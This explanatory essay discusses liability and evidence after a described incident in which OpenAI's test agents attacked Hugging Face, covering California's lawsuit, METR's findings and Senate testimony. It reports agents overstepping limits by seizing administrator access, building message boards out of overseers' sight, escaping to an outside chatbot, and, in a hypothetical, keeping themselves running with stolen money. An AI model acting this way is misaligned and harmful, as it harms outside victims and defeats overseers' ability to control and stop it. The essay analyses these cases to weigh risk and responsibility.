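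### Who does California hold responsible?

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI became a public nuisance by developing powerful models without the safeguards they needed, and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by deceiving the public with its promises about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away profits from the practices he calls risky. He is also seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued.

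CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says that it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, notes that OpenAI itself said in August that agents can take dangerous actions no human directed.

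OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned, and the state does not claim that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. They disagree about who could have stopped it. A zoo that leaves a gate open is responsible for what its tiger does, even though no one controls the tiger. Similarly, if a court accepts Bonta's theory that the company was at fault, that would not make the incident misuse.

The METR investigation gives the state some support. Agents had gained administrator access to the software service by 26 June and were already leaving messages there. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaw that had given the agents that access, and replaced the service with a fresh copy. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had built two new message boards. OpenAI therefore had warning that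 agents would misuse the service, and its repair did not remove their ability to communicate. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on another company, and the court has not yet tested any of the evidence.

The number of incidents is also in dispute. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company allegedly noticed within minutes that an agent had reached an outside chatbot, but the training run continued for two hours before a person stepped in.

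If that is true, noticing a problem and stopping it are separate skills, and a company may have one without the other. METR president Chris Painter discussed the difficulty of noticing in his evidence to a Senate hearing on 30 September, published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), he warned that agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work. The catalogue depends on what companies choose to publish, which is a good reason to agree with him.

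*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes another case besides California's. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a suit under the state's computer-access law, seeking an order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

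The computer-access suit raises the question of who committed a break-in that no person decided on. Lieu's office points out that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. But criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, and lawyers at a panel for Congress warned against assuming that a developer had one just because its agent broke the law. In Keith (2026), *Panel*, a report of that discussion, the former federal official Aaron Rieke expects lawyers to focus on the company's conduct and not on the model. A negligence claim, for example, would require a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a recognised injury caused by that failure. None of these depends on the agents' goals, so a court could decide who is liable without deciding whether the agents were misaligned.

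### A criminal's agent whose operator is gone

Suppose a criminal rents a server for six months, instructs a group of agents to steal card numbers from 1,000 online shops, and is arrested the next day. The agents keep trying shops and sending whatever they find to a mailbox that nobody reads.

The three questions have different answers here. The criminal wanted the harm and chose the targets, so by the first question this is misuse. It remains misuse however long the agents run, because running longer doesn't give them a motive of their own. But the criminal can no longer stop the agents, which now depends on the companies that rent out the server and supply the model, or on the victims.

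The agents may also become a rogue deployment if the criminal dies and nobody else knows about them, even though they would still be carrying out his wishes. While he is alive in his cell, they are not one, because he knows about them and permitted them. By contrast, OpenAI had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face and knew they were running, but had not permitted what they were doing. Agents can therefore be a rogue deployment without being misaligned, or the reverse.

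The label would change if the agents began to pursue something the criminal had not asked for. Suppose they use some of the stolen cards to pay the rent on their server. If he told them to keep themselves running, they are obeying him. If they paid because they can't steal cards once the server is off, the theft still serves his purpose, but they made the decision to keep themselves running with a stranger's money. If they keep renting servers after they have tried all 1,000 shops and the job is finished, misuse no longer explains what they are doing.

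Real cases would rarely be this clear. A vague instruction such as "make money from these shops" covers nearly anything, which makes it hard to say when an agent has departed from it. As shops close and passwords change, the agents also have to decide for themselves what the criminal would have wanted. The longer they run, the more their behaviour reflects the model's own tendencies rather than his orders. Investigators who find such a system should look at its logs for the first important choice that its instructions don't explain.

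The law is not ready for this either. According to Keith, the panel thought liability could be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, when several parties have modified an open-source model, or when no person intended the harm. An agent that a criminal sets up on a modified open-weight model and then abandons could eventually meet all three conditions.

### Is evidence from misuse now redundant?

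Crimes committed with AI provide almost no evidence about whether current agents will ever break into a stranger's systems unasked. The July attack and the METR catalogue are more relevant to that question.

Even in hacking, the criminal cases are still useful evidence of what AI systems can do. The Hugging Face attackers had hundreds of helpers, days of computing at OpenAI's expense, an unreleased model and no program blocking their attacks. An AI system on its own would have few of these advantages. The Cairn agents that attacked online shops ran cheaply, so they are better evidence of what a poorly equipped system could do. They also attacked enough sites to give some idea of a success rate, which an attack on one company can't.

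The cases of autonomous harm provide very little evidence about risks other than hacking. The agents at Hugging Face had no need to earn money, win over the public or handle dangerous materials. They did persuade other agents, mostly copies of the same model, but that is poor evidence of how well they could persuade people. An agent that needed money to finish a task might commit fraud as readily as these agents stole. If it did, the best available guide to what would happen next would be the record of what criminals have achieved with AI, and of the identity checks and frozen accounts that stopped them.

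The two kinds of evidence fit together in a simple formula:

successful harms per day = tasks per day × chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds

In the earlier invented example, a company's agents did a million tasks a day and took ten harmful steps. If each step were an attempted fraud and one attempt in 20 worked, one fraud would succeed every two days on average. Propensity tests, or incidents in which nobody told an AI to do harm, can be used to estimate how often agents really make such attempts, and criminals' use of AI can help estimate how often the attempts succeed.

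Reports of misuse in fraud, propaganda and weapons can show roughly how bad an attempt by an AI agent would be, but not how likely an agent is to try without orders. In those fields, we can estimate the harm years before anyone knows the likelihood. In hacking, the gap was shorter, because the first large attack that no person wanted came within a year of the first reported espionage campaign in which an agent did most of the work.
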